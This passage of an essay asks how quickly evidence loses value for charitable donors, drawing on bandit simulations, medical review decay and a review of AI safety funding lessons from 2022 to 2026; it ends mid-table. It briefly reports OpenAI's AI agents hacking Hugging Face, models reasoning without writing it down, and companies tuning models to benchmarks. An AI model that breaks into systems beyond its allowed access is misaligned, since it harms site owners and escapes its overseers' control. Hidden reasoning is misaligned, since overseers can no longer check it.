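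Turbulence also made organisations explore more without their deciding to. As the options they had favoured began to do worse than expected, they came to rate all the options more similarly and switched between them more often. The spread of these beliefs was nearly a third smaller with an 8% shock probability than with no shocks. A funder who has lost confidence in every programme will probably change grantees more often already, so also adopting a policy of trying new things could lead to too much switching.

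The best search intensity also depended on the direction of change. It was higher when shocks tended to improve the options, because organisations stayed with a choice that was doing well without realising that the others had also improved. This might apply to AI safety if better research tools made most projects more productive.

Posen and Levinthal give the example of two carmakers after oil prices rose and the US housing market collapsed. General Motors moved resources into the Volt, an electric car. By the time it went on sale in 2010, oil was cheaper and a recession had made buyers more sensitive to price. Ford concentrated on improving its existing engines and models. The comparison shows the risk of exploration that takes years to produce a result. It doesn't prove that Ford was right, because, as they acknowledge, later rises in fuel prices might still make the Volt worthwhile. A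 donor who commissions a three-year trial in a changing field takes a similar risk to General Motors.

### What happens when the learner drops old evidence

Like the donor in the previous section who ignored drift, Posen and Levinthal's organisations weigh all their past results equally, even after a shock. An option with a long record of success can therefore go bad and keep its good reputation through a long run of failures.

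LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) argued in *Pack Light on the Move* that this makes the organisations poor learners, and that 500 periods are too few to show their long-run performance. They repeated the simulations with two new learning rules. Under the simpler rule, once an option has at least 30 results, the organisation compares the average of the first half of its record with the average of the second half each time it picks that option. The larger the difference, the more likely it is to delete the first half. Under the fuller rule, whenever the organisation deletes old results, it also resets its belief to 50% for every option it hasn't tried since the previous deletion, because a shock may have improved those options.

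LiCalzi and Marchiori averaged 5,000 simulations for each result, using horizons of 500 and 5,000 periods and shock probabilities from 0.5% to 32%. Over 5,000 periods, the best search intensity fell as turbulence rose across that whole range. It increased only between no turbulence and the lowest level, and they regard the hump in the original curve as an artefact of including the zero-turbulence point. Over 500 periods, the best intensity also fell overall under the fuller rule but stayed fairly flat under the simpler one.

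So the case for searching less in a turbulent world still holds after the correction, and it applies more generally. But organisations with the same search intensity setting switch options more often when turbulence is high, so a lower best setting doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation should try fewer new things than it would in a calmer world.

Performance, measured by average reward per period, depended heavily on the learning rule. Random choice scores 0% and constant success scores 100%. With a search intensity of 0.5 over 5,000 periods, the original rule scored 61% in a stable world, about 20% when the shock probability was 0.5%, and almost 0% when it was 32%. Both forgetting rules did clearly better than the original at every shock probability above zero, and they stayed slightly above random choice even at the highest. The fuller forgetting rule did better in the long run,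 which suggests that funders should re-examine the programmes they once rejected as well as the ones they like.

Forgetting barely lowered performance in the stable world, where the simpler rule scored 61% and the fuller rule, which deletes results, scored 60%. Although all the deleted evidence was still valid, deleting it gave a second chance to options that had failed early through bad luck. After 5,000 periods, organisations using the simpler rule had tried 67% of the options fewer than 15 times, compared with 31% for those using the fuller rule. The organisations also had thousands of results and could spare some, whereas a donor with only ten evaluations has less room to discard five.

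The seller in *Chasing Demand* should test more as change increases, while these organisations should mostly search less. The speed of change probably explains part of the difference. The seller's variation budget is fixed over a long horizon, so the seller has time to use most findings. In the bandit, an option keeps its success rate for 400 periods on average at the lowest level of turbulence, but for only about six at the highest. At that rate, most of the ten options would change before the organisation had tried them all.

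In these terms, a donor may face fast change even if years pass between changes. Someone who makes grants twice a year, in a field where the value of a typical programme changes every three years, gets six rounds of grants between changes. That is about as turbulent as the most turbulent case LiCalzi and Marchiori tested, where even the best rules barely beat random choice. The comparison assumes that the donor learns only from their own grants, one at a time.

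### How far a waiting donor resembles these agents

In these models, every seller and organisation acts and earns something in every period, and none can save a turn for later. When Posen and Levinthal recommend exploitation, they mean using the option that looks best today, which for a donor would mean funding the best current programme. A donor who holds a reserve is neither exploring nor exploiting with that money. The finding that rapid change can make exploration less worthwhile therefore does not support waiting, and it weakens one reason to wait, the hope of learning a lot from experiments in the meantime.

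Waiting donors can also learn by reading about trials that other people fund. This puts them in much the same position as the "passive" observer in older research on detecting change, who can't influence what there is to observe and whom Keskin and Zeevi contrast with their seller. Donors don't need to ration this evidence because it is free, and only the ceiling from the previous section limits what they can know.

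The results about how much learning to buy apply to evidence that won't exist unless the donor pays for it, which may be much of the evidence in AI safety. If every funder has given up on some kind of programme, nobody will find out just by watching that it has started to work.

Early learning is also worth much more to a donor who is already giving, because they can use each finding while it is still likely to hold. Suppose that knowing which of the two programmes from the first section is better gains half a unit of good per dollar, and that this lesson has a constant 20% chance of failing each year, after which the donor is back to guessing. A donor who learns the answer today and spends $1 million a year for ten years gains about 2.2 million units. A donor who learns it today but spends the whole $10 million in year ten gains about 0.7 million. If the second donor instead learns the answer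 just before spending, they gain the full 5 million.

Unlike the organisations in the bandit, which have to risk a whole turn to learn anything, a donor can run a small trial and apply the result to a much larger sum. In the same example, suppose that a $2 million trial reveals the better programme for certain, and that the lesson has a half-life of two years. Spent on the programmes instead, at 1.5 units per dollar, the $2 million would have produced 3 million units of good. For a donor with $100 million, the trial is worth running if they will spend the rest, all at once, within about eight years of getting the result. For a donor with $10 million, the limit is about ten months.

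This favours large reserves, as long as a small trial can show how a programme would do with far more money and the result arrives in time. A seller sees the effect of a new price at once, but if a trial takes two years to report and its findings describe conditions at the start, one half-life has already passed by the time it reports.

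## How quickly evidence about what works goes out of date

The examples in the last two sections used an assumed speed of change. Social scientists, medical researchers and economists have tried to find out how long real findings last, though they mean different things by "out of date".

A finding has *temporal validity* if it still holds when somebody later wants to use it. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that social science has progressed only because researchers produced new knowledge faster than old knowledge expired. He thinks this is no longer true of research on online behaviour, because the internet changes too quickly for academics to keep up.

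Suppose a field produces 10 useful findings a year, and a constant share of those still valid expires each year. The number of valid findings stops growing once as many expire as appear, which happens at 10 divided by the yearly rate of expiry. If findings have a half-life of 5.5 years, the field levels off at about 79 valid findings. If the half-life is one year, it levels off at about 14. So if its subject starts to change faster, a field can lose knowledge while publishing as much as ever. Munger mentions a suggestion that humanity may already have passed "peak knowledge" for this reason. He is more hopeful, because computers also help researchers produce knowledge faster.

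### Conditions with no past cases

Munger starts from a method for predicting what a programme will do in a new place, which the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer used for job training. Researchers measure the effect of training on each kind of participant, then reweight the results to match the new place's population. This works only if the places don't differ in any other way that matters. The original study must also include every kind of person in the new place, because a missing group has no result to reweight.

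Applying past evidence to the future is like applying it to a new place, except that the future can contain conditions that have never existed before. Munger gives the example of governments that used to get favourable coverage by censoring the media. By the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings in the Middle East in the early 2010s, enough people had camera phones and internet access that censorship no longer worked this way. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped a researcher predict this, because even perfect data on every earlier case would have included none in which most people owned a smartphone.

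He also gives the example of Western political scientists who put a lot of effort into interpreting the Soviet Union's secretive communications in the mid-20th century. Most of this expertise became useless after 1989.

Extrapolation sometimes works. Munger describes a study by Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii of how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. They had census data from 166 combinations of country and year. With data from more than 50 of these, their models could generally predict the effect in other countries and years without bias. But if a country strictly enforced a two-child limit, the effect there would be zero, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier censuses.

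Munger accepts that some old knowledge must carry over to new conditions. Researchers can look for the most similar past case, but they need theory, or at least judgement, to decide whether it is similar enough, because the data can't show this. He also wants political scientists to do more plain description, which takes fewer resources to keep up to date than experiments. The Pew Research Center, for instance, asked Americans about social media before its political importance was obvious, and nobody could collect that data now.

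### A study that was old when it came out

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 independent academics on experiments around the US presidential election. In one experiment, they showed some users posts in chronological order instead of an algorithmic feed. The results came out in 2023. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, calls the study "already historical" because Instagram had made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021 to compete with TikTok.

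This shows that conditions changed, but the effect of a chronological feed might still be much the same today. As Munger says, nobody can repeat the experiment to check, because the old Instagram no longer exists.

The longer a study takes and the faster its subject changes, the more likely its findings are to be out of date when they arrive. Munger compares these two factors in later work, according to a discussion in Mark Rubin's newsletter about research methods. For example, it takes decades to find out how kindergarten affects lifetime earnings, so the answer may come too late even if kindergartens change slowly.

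### Whether the argument is too pessimistic

Munger sharpened his argument in *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023). Researchers need knowledge of a setting to apply a finding there. For a prediction, that setting is in the future, which nobody can know. He concluded that rigorous studies of cause and effect are too expensive where knowledge decays fast enough.

In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) replied that this is too pessimistic about what researchers can do in practice. Even a randomised trial relies on assumptions, such as that treating one person doesn't affect the others. People also reasonably assume that a light switch will work tomorrow as it did today, because they understand the mechanism. Jang and colleagues think researchers should look for reasonable assumptions about the future, as they already do about everything else.

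They add that findings can be useful even if the exact numbers don't carry over. The economist Herbert Simon described the germ theory of disease as advice to look for a microorganism when you encounter a new disease. The advice is often wrong, since many diseases have other causes, but it has been extremely useful.

Jang and colleagues also point out that change often has causes that researchers can study. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasting models fail partly because people learn and adapt. For example, when health authorities published death rates from surgery, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and sicker patients seem to have done worse as a result. Someone who had thought about the hospitals' incentives might have predicted this.

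Munger's conclusion follows if knowledge requires a guarantee from data alone. But by that standard, nobody knows that the light switch will work tomorrow either, so the argument doesn't help identify which findings will soon go out of date. A donor doesn't need a guarantee either, since a better than even chance was enough in the example of the two programmes.

Jang and colleagues show that assumptions about the future can be reasonable. However, part of their defence concerns other benefits of research, such as understanding how a particular society works, whereas a donor choosing between two grants needs to know whether the one that used to be better still is. Neither side measured how often findings fail to hold, which a donor would need to know to decide how long to wait.

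### Results that change from year to year

Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, measured how much the same investment earns in different years. In India, they used data from 2005 to 2011 on farmers' planting-time spending and profits. Farmers invest more when the official forecast predicts a good monsoon, so the forecasts helped separate the effect of investing from other differences between farmers. In northern Ghana, they used three years of data on 1,352 households. An earlier experiment had randomly given some of these farmers cash or rainfall insurance, which led them to invest more.

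Returns depended heavily on rainfall in both countries. Rosenzweig and Udry combined this finding with 26 years of rainfall records from India and 65 from Ghana to calculate how close a single year's return would come to the long-run average. The chance of being within 30 percentage points was 4% in both countries, and the chance of being within 50 points was 6%. These figures assume that researchers measure each year's return perfectly and that only rainfall varies, so the real chances would be lower.

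In one group of Ghanaian villages, the estimated return was 54% in the first year, −192% in the second and 248% in the third. Some of this variation is measurement error, but even after a cautious correction the estimates were 32%, −112% and 146%.

The probabilities look so low partly because the returns are so large. The estimated average return in India was over 600%, so 30 percentage points either way is a narrow range. In Ghana, the returns that Rosenzweig and Udry estimated directly also varied less than their rainfall calculation implies. With measurement error removed, the standard deviation across places and years was about 150 points. If returns follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of single-year results would fall within 50 points of the average. That is much better than 6%, but a single year's result would still be a poor basis for a large investment.

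The problem also occurs outside farming. Among men working in Indonesian cities, the estimated return to a year of schooling was about 15% in 1993 and 10% in 1999, and it tended to rise with the price of oil. The economist Esther Duflo estimated a return of 7% using earnings from 1995. Rosenzweig and Udry found that oil prices were fairly typical that year, but that data from 2000 would have made the estimate about a fifth too high. The evidence from small firms in Sri Lanka is weaker. Returns were about 25% lower in one season than in the others, but the differences between individual quarters could have been due to chance.

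They also cite work on a well-known trial of deworming in Kenya, which took place when the weather had made worm infections unusually common. The estimated benefits may be up to twice what they would have been in a year with typical rainfall.

This variation doesn't show that the findings went out of date. Rosenzweig and Udry treat each year's rainfall as a fresh draw from an unchanging distribution, so a result from twenty years ago predicts next year as well as one from last year does, although neither is much use alone. In the local level model, this variation is part of the noise, *r*, rather than the drift, *q*, so studying more years solves the problem.

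A donor who mistakes this noise for drift may discard the earlier of two conflicting results as out of date, when the weather was different and both should count. To tell noise from drift, researchers need to record the conditions that matter during each trial and know how often those conditions occur.

### How long medical reviews last

The best measurements of how evidence ages come from medicine. Systematic reviews gather all the trials on a medical question and usually combine their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and counted a review as needing an update if new trials changed whether an important result was statistically significant, or changed the size of an effect by at least half. New information about harms and new caveats that would affect doctors' decisions also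 counted.

By this definition, 57 of the 100 reviews eventually needed an update, and the median time until they did was 5.5 years, equivalent to a constant rate of about 13% a year. At that rate, 22% of the reviews would have needed an update within two years, and 23% did. A constant depreciation rate therefore fits these early years well, but the rate varied widely between topics. Reviews about cardiovascular conditions went out of date 2.7 times as fast as the rest.

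Publishing delays also shortened the time that reviews stayed current after they came out. Seven already needed an update on the day they were published. Only 11% needed an update within two years of the end of the search for trials. A donor who reads a new review may therefore be relying on a search that ended a year or more earlier.

Reviews go out of date faster in fields that produce a lot of research. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median review in such fields is out of date in just under three years. It also describes researchers who had to screen 11,000 new publications when they tried to update a three-year-old review of animal studies of nerve pain.

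An important new trial often leaves a review's conclusion unchanged. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers, published in 2010. By June 2017, 43% of them had been updated. Of the 204 updated reviews that combined trial results for a main outcome, only 8 (about 4%) changed their conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* cites earlier figures of 3% to 9%.

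Cochrane once had a policy of updating reviews every two years. If 4% of conclusions change in that time, the half-life of a conclusion is about 35 years. This estimate is rough, because the gaps between updates varied and more than half of the reviews were never updated. It is still several times longer than 5.5 years, and most of the gap probably comes from differences in definition.

Donors need a definition somewhere between these two. They care whether new evidence would change where their money goes, which can happen without reversing the conclusion. The estimates for the two programmes in GiveWell's sample calculation differed by only a tenth, so a 50% change in either could easily reverse their ranking, even if both programmes clearly worked.

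A more basic problem with using these figures to measure decay is that medical reviews go out of date mostly because researchers run new trials, while the drugs go on affecting patients as they did before. The median of 5.5 years therefore partly measures how quickly a well-funded field learns, which is a reason to wait, since a donor who waits benefits from the new trials. A lesson about an AI company can go out of date because the company has changed, even if no one has learned anything new.

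### How fast company research loses value

Economists measure depreciation more directly when they value companies' research and development. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2020) uses US government data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how quickly past research stops contributing to profits in high-tech industries. The rates varied by industry but were generally higher than the 15% a year that economists had traditionally assumed. At 15% a year, research loses half its value in 4.6 years, so the half-life in most of these industries was shorter.

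These rates are probably too high for a charitable donor, even in the same industry. A company's research loses value when a rival copies it, because the company can no longer charge extra for the result. But if other people copy useful safety research, the donor who funded it has succeeded.

The table shows how much the measured lifetimes differ. Each yearly rate is calculated from the half-life, or the half-life from the rate, using the formula in the first section.

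| Evidence | Sample | Out of date when | Half-life or median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews (Shojania and colleagues) | 100 reviews, 1995–2005 | New evidence changes an important result or adds an important caveat | 5.5 years | 13% |
| Reviews in busy fields (*Systematic online living evidence summaries*) | Fields with many new studies | The review is no longer up to date | Just under 3 years | Over 23% |
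| Conclusions of medical reviews (*Time-to-update of systematic reviews*) | 204 updates of reviews from 2010 | The conclusion changes | Roughly 35 years | 2% |
| Company research (Li and Hall) | US high-tech industries, 1987–2007 | It stops contributing to profits | Mostly under 4.6 years | Mostly over 15% |

### Why these rates don't transfer to AI safety

A donor who applies the wrong one of these rates to AI safety could badly misjudge how much a lesson is worth. Suppose the donor acts on a lesson three years after learning it. The chance that the lesson still holds is 69% if the half-life is 5.5 years, but about 12% if it is one year. In the example of the two programmes, the shorter half-life reduces the expected gain from 0.34 to 0.06 units of good per dollar.

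Medical reviews go out of date when new trials are published, so how long they seem to last depends on how much research is funded. If a donor measured AI safety lessons in the same way, the lessons might appear to last for decades simply because nobody had checked them. Models of AI safety spending therefore have to rely on guesses about how quickly lessons lose value.

Rosenzweig and Udry could work out what a normal year looks like because they had decades of rainfall records. AI has no comparable record. A donor who sees that a programme worked in 2024 and failed in 2026 can't look up how unusual either year was, so they will find it hard to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

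Findings about AI can also expire because people use them. Jang and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used test of what language models know. Companies have a strong incentive to adapt their models to do well on such tests, so a high score may become a worse guide to ability as the test becomes better known. A commenter on Rubin's newsletter makes a similar point about psychology, where publishing an effect can help make it disappear.

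An average rate doesn't show whether lessons fail separately or together. The 100 medical reviews covered many different treatments, so a surprising trial of a heart drug had no effect on most of the other reviews. Lessons about AI safety often depend on the same few companies and governments. Suppose a donor has ten lessons, each with an even chance of lasting five years. If they fail independently, about five will probably still hold after five years, but if all ten depend on one company continuing to listen to outside researchers, either all of them will hold or none will.

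## Which lessons about AI safety have held since 2022

Nobody has measured how fast lessons about AI safety go out of date. But between 2022 and 2024, several AI companies, funders and researchers published what they thought they had learned, and a donor can now check some of it against what has happened since.

Lessons that failed are easier to find than lessons that held, because people tend to explain why they changed their minds but have little reason to return to a subject they were right about. A fair check therefore has to include lessons that held. A lesson counts as having held if a donor who still relied on it in December 2026 would not be misled.

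Many of the lessons come from Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety work in 2015, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### Methods

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use its language model GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI's staff found over the next two years. They had prepared mainly for propaganda and malicious software, but they also caught people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. They concluded that misuse often takes forms a company doesn't expect.

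That lesson has held. By 2026 even debates about AI had become a target. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned. Some of the harm no longer came from users. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, a swarm of OpenAI's own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2026.

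OpenAI's lesson about the length of misleading text has held only in part. The company at first limited how much text GPT-3 could produce, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. In a pilot study, the limits made little difference to how often users broke the rules, and staff came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. Some later campaigns fit this view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram.

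But in August 2026 OpenAI reported on a much more elaborate Russian operation. Its investigators traced some AI-generated social media posts to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, with an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. A donor who decided in 2022 to fund only monitoring of short posts would have missed most of this, although the campaign seems to have reached so few people that the mistake might not have mattered much.

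OpenAI's staff also found in 2022 that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often failed to reflect the risks they saw in practice. Benchmarks are still a poor guide for donors, partly because models now outgrow them so quickly. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Fable used tools, so the two scores aren't quite comparable. Even so, a donor who still believed then that models failed nearly all of these questions would have been badly wrong.

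Open Philanthropy's technical team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better benchmarks for AI agents. Its chief executive, Berger (2025), writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them, but that new benchmarks regularly became obsolete soon after release. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) notes that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, was also struggling to keep measuring how long a software task AI can complete, because models were completing nearly all of its test tasks. So the lesson that the field needs better tests has lasted much longer than the results of any one test.

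Results that are reassuring only because models are still weak can quickly become outdated. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives biological weapons as one example of disagreement among grantees. RAND, a US research institute, had reported that the language models available at the time didn't increase the risk of a biological attack, while other researchers had found that models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their models were approaching the thresholds they had set for helping someone design a biological weapon. RAND may still be right about the models it tested, but by then a donor needed to know about newer ones.

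METR drew a similar conclusion about *misalignment*, where an AI system acts in ways its developers didn't intend. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or training. The finding is too recent to test, but because it depends on those limits, a donor can't assume it applies to a much more capable model.

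### Whether researchers can study single neurons

One of the best-known lessons in *interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work inside, is now in dispute. Anthropic (2023) argued that a neuron, the basic unit of a network, is not a natural unit for people to study, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the concepts before studying them. A donor choosing among interpretability projects in 2024 had good reason to favour this approach.

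Much of the evidence from 2026 favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread the original evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had once accepted the standard view.

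*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Across the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

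Other evidence is less encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published later the same month, tested 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family. But they needed more neurons for each *token* (a word or part of a word), and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a researcher studying a large model may have to follow many of them.

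If Cammarata is right, the lesson of 2023 was mostly a mistake rather than a truth that became outdated. But the networks also changed. Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. According to Cammarata, later design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

A donor who waited from 2023 to 2026 would have gained only modestly from this dispute, since the older tools are still useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

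Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how its models work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. A donor who had waited to find out which research would lead to full understanding would now also have to ask whether full understanding is still the most useful goal to fund.

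### The lesson that held back technical research

The clearest example of an outdated lesson is the one Open Philanthropy drew from the disappointing results of its earlier technical grants, which it published only after abandoning it. The organisation committed roughly $50 million to technical research on AI safety in 2024, and in March 2025 Berger wrote that this spending had been too slow. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior staff, but after its earlier disappointment it also "didn't update fast enough on how AI progress was changing the potential returns".

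The staff's disappointment may well have been justified at first. Researchers had been trying to study dangers that AI systems were still too weak to show. As models improved, researchers could test specific predictions about those dangers and try out remedies. Coefficient Giving reports that by early 2025 a lack of money and talent had replaced a lack of useful research directions as the main obstacle. In 2025 it made over 200 grants for technical safety work, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

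The evidence that the new lesson is better comes from the funder itself, and Berger acknowledged in 2025 that it was not yet clear how the expansion would turn out. Still, the case shows how an old lesson can lead a donor to wait too long. Poor results from past grants seemed to justify holding back, even though the conditions behind those results were disappearing.

Part of the difficulty was guessing how fast AI would advance. By March 2024, two of Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed about future spending on computing power. Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, argued that growth in spending was slowing and might soon flatten out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expected spending to keep rising steeply. Epoch's forecast has held up much better. Epoch reports that by 2025 companies were building single data centres that cost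 tens of billions of dollars. In the 2026 letter, Berger admits that he too had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, and that people who expected very capable AI soon had predicted much more accurately than he had.

### Actors

In 2022, anyone planning to fund AI safety had to consider what the FTX Future Fund would do. It was the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Open Philanthropy expected it to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from pandemics and AI. FTX collapsed late that year, and its fraud became public.

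The collapse was a break in the sense of the first section. Berger explained that it more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected all donors to spend on these risks. His staff's rule of thumb is that a 1% fall in a field's funding makes an extra dollar there about 1% more effective. By that rule, an extra dollar now did more than twice as much good, though the projects themselves had not changed. Some earlier grants also looked worse. When money seemed plentiful, Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for conferences and retreats. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy found that the grant no longer met its standard and asked the owners to sell.

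In March 2024, the lesson was that money for reducing catastrophic risks was much scarcer than people had thought. That is now only partly true. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving still found that funding fell well short of the opportunities in its fields, but new donors have arrived. The OpenAI Foundation now has a programme on making society resilient to AI, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Anthropic went public in November.

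The important companies have changed less. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, called the US plausibly the most important country for AI policy because the leading companies were there. They still are, but their lead looks less secure. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download, came close to American models released only months earlier. A donor can still focus on a few American companies, but influencing them now addresses less of the problem.

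Outside evaluators matter much more than they did in 2022. OpenAI's post from that year mostly describes the company testing its own models, with some help from outside experts. Since then, the US, UK and Japanese governments have set up institutes to study AI safety, and companies have let independent groups examine their work. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped start.

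This supports a more optimistic lesson from Berger's 2024 review, that early grants had prepared people to help when AI suddenly became a public issue. The training programme MATS is another example. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. The first MATS group had five fellows, and the programme now takes several groups a year of around 100 each. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Nobody knows how many would have done so anyway, but without the early grants, today's donors would probably have fewer experienced people to fund.

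Berger also admitted in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. Its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the staff handling them had only doubled. The lesson still held in 2026, when Coefficient Giving described its grantmakers' time as scarce and planned to hire about 70 people. It had also just lost three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers. A funder can lose lessons that are still true when experienced staff leave, although in this case some of the work continues at other research groups.

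In the same review, Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had been wrong to delay its work on lead poisoning. It commissioned a report that came out in 2021, then took another two and a half years to launch a programme. At each stage its staff had a sensible reason to gather more information, and that information kept supporting the case for acting. The problem of lead poisoning changes very little, so Open Philanthropy lost time but what it had learned stayed valid. A year later Berger admitted to a similar delay in technical AI safety, where earlier lessons were going out of date in the meantime.

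### Policy

Two years before Muehlhauser published his 12 ideas in April 2023, he had found it hard to name any policy goal that would clearly help. He wrote that much had changed since then. He now wanted the government to license large clusters of AI chips and the development of the most advanced models. Companies would have to report dangerous incidents and test their models, with independent auditors doing some of the testing. His other ideas included export controls on models, clearer legal liability and ways to shut down data centres in an emergency.

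Muehlhauser stressed that these were tentative, and that politics can shift suddenly. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmakers and AI research, but he now suspected that they did more harm than good, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner.

Events over the next year would have encouraged an advocate working from this list. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. In March 2024, Berger cited new legislation, international meetings and safety institutes as signs that AI policy had become much more tractable.

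That lesson held for less than a year. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model and protected employees who reported problems. A much-discussed series of forums in the US Senate led to no meaningful legislation. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Paris summit the next month, a successor to the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, gave safety little attention.

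In March 2025 Berger described a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation and admitted that he hadn't foreseen its strength. He thought the original California bill had mobilised some influential opponents, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped. So the efforts that seemed to confirm the earlier lesson may have helped make it false.

But a donor who gave up on policy at that point would also have been wrong. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a narrower law in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). SB 1047 would also have required yearly independent audits, which SB 53 left out. In July 2026 Illinois passed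 SB 315, which makes them compulsory for large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The conclusion that audits were politically impossible would therefore have held for less than two years.

At the national level, the US has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 companies signed an accord with the Trump administration, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month.

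Much of the content of Muehlhauser's list has held up. Two of its 12 ideas, independent audits and incident reporting, are now law in at least one state. Licensing has done badly, since none of these state laws requires a licence to develop a model or assemble a large cluster, and even Biden's order required only reports.

The advocate would have done less well at choosing where to work. Muehlhauser guessed that the US could act first and then persuade other influential countries to follow. Instead, the EU gained binding powers while the US government was still collecting promises, and the strictest American rules came from the states. A grant restricted to a campaign in Washington in 2023 would have achieved little by early 2025, whereas a group free to move could have taken the same ideas to Sacramento, Albany or Springfield.

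Nobody yet knows whether these policies reduce the risks from AI. Muehlhauser warned that any of his ideas might prove harmful, and New York's law hasn't taken effect. Events have tested his judgement of which ideas governments might accept, but not his more important judgement of which would help.

### What the cases can show about rates

The table covers 15 of these lessons. It leaves out Open Philanthropy's disappointment with technical research, since the organisation published that lesson only because it had not held up.

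| Lesson | Published | What changed by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | | | |
| Misuse takes unexpected forms | OpenAI, March 2022 | AI agents began causing harm themselves | Held |
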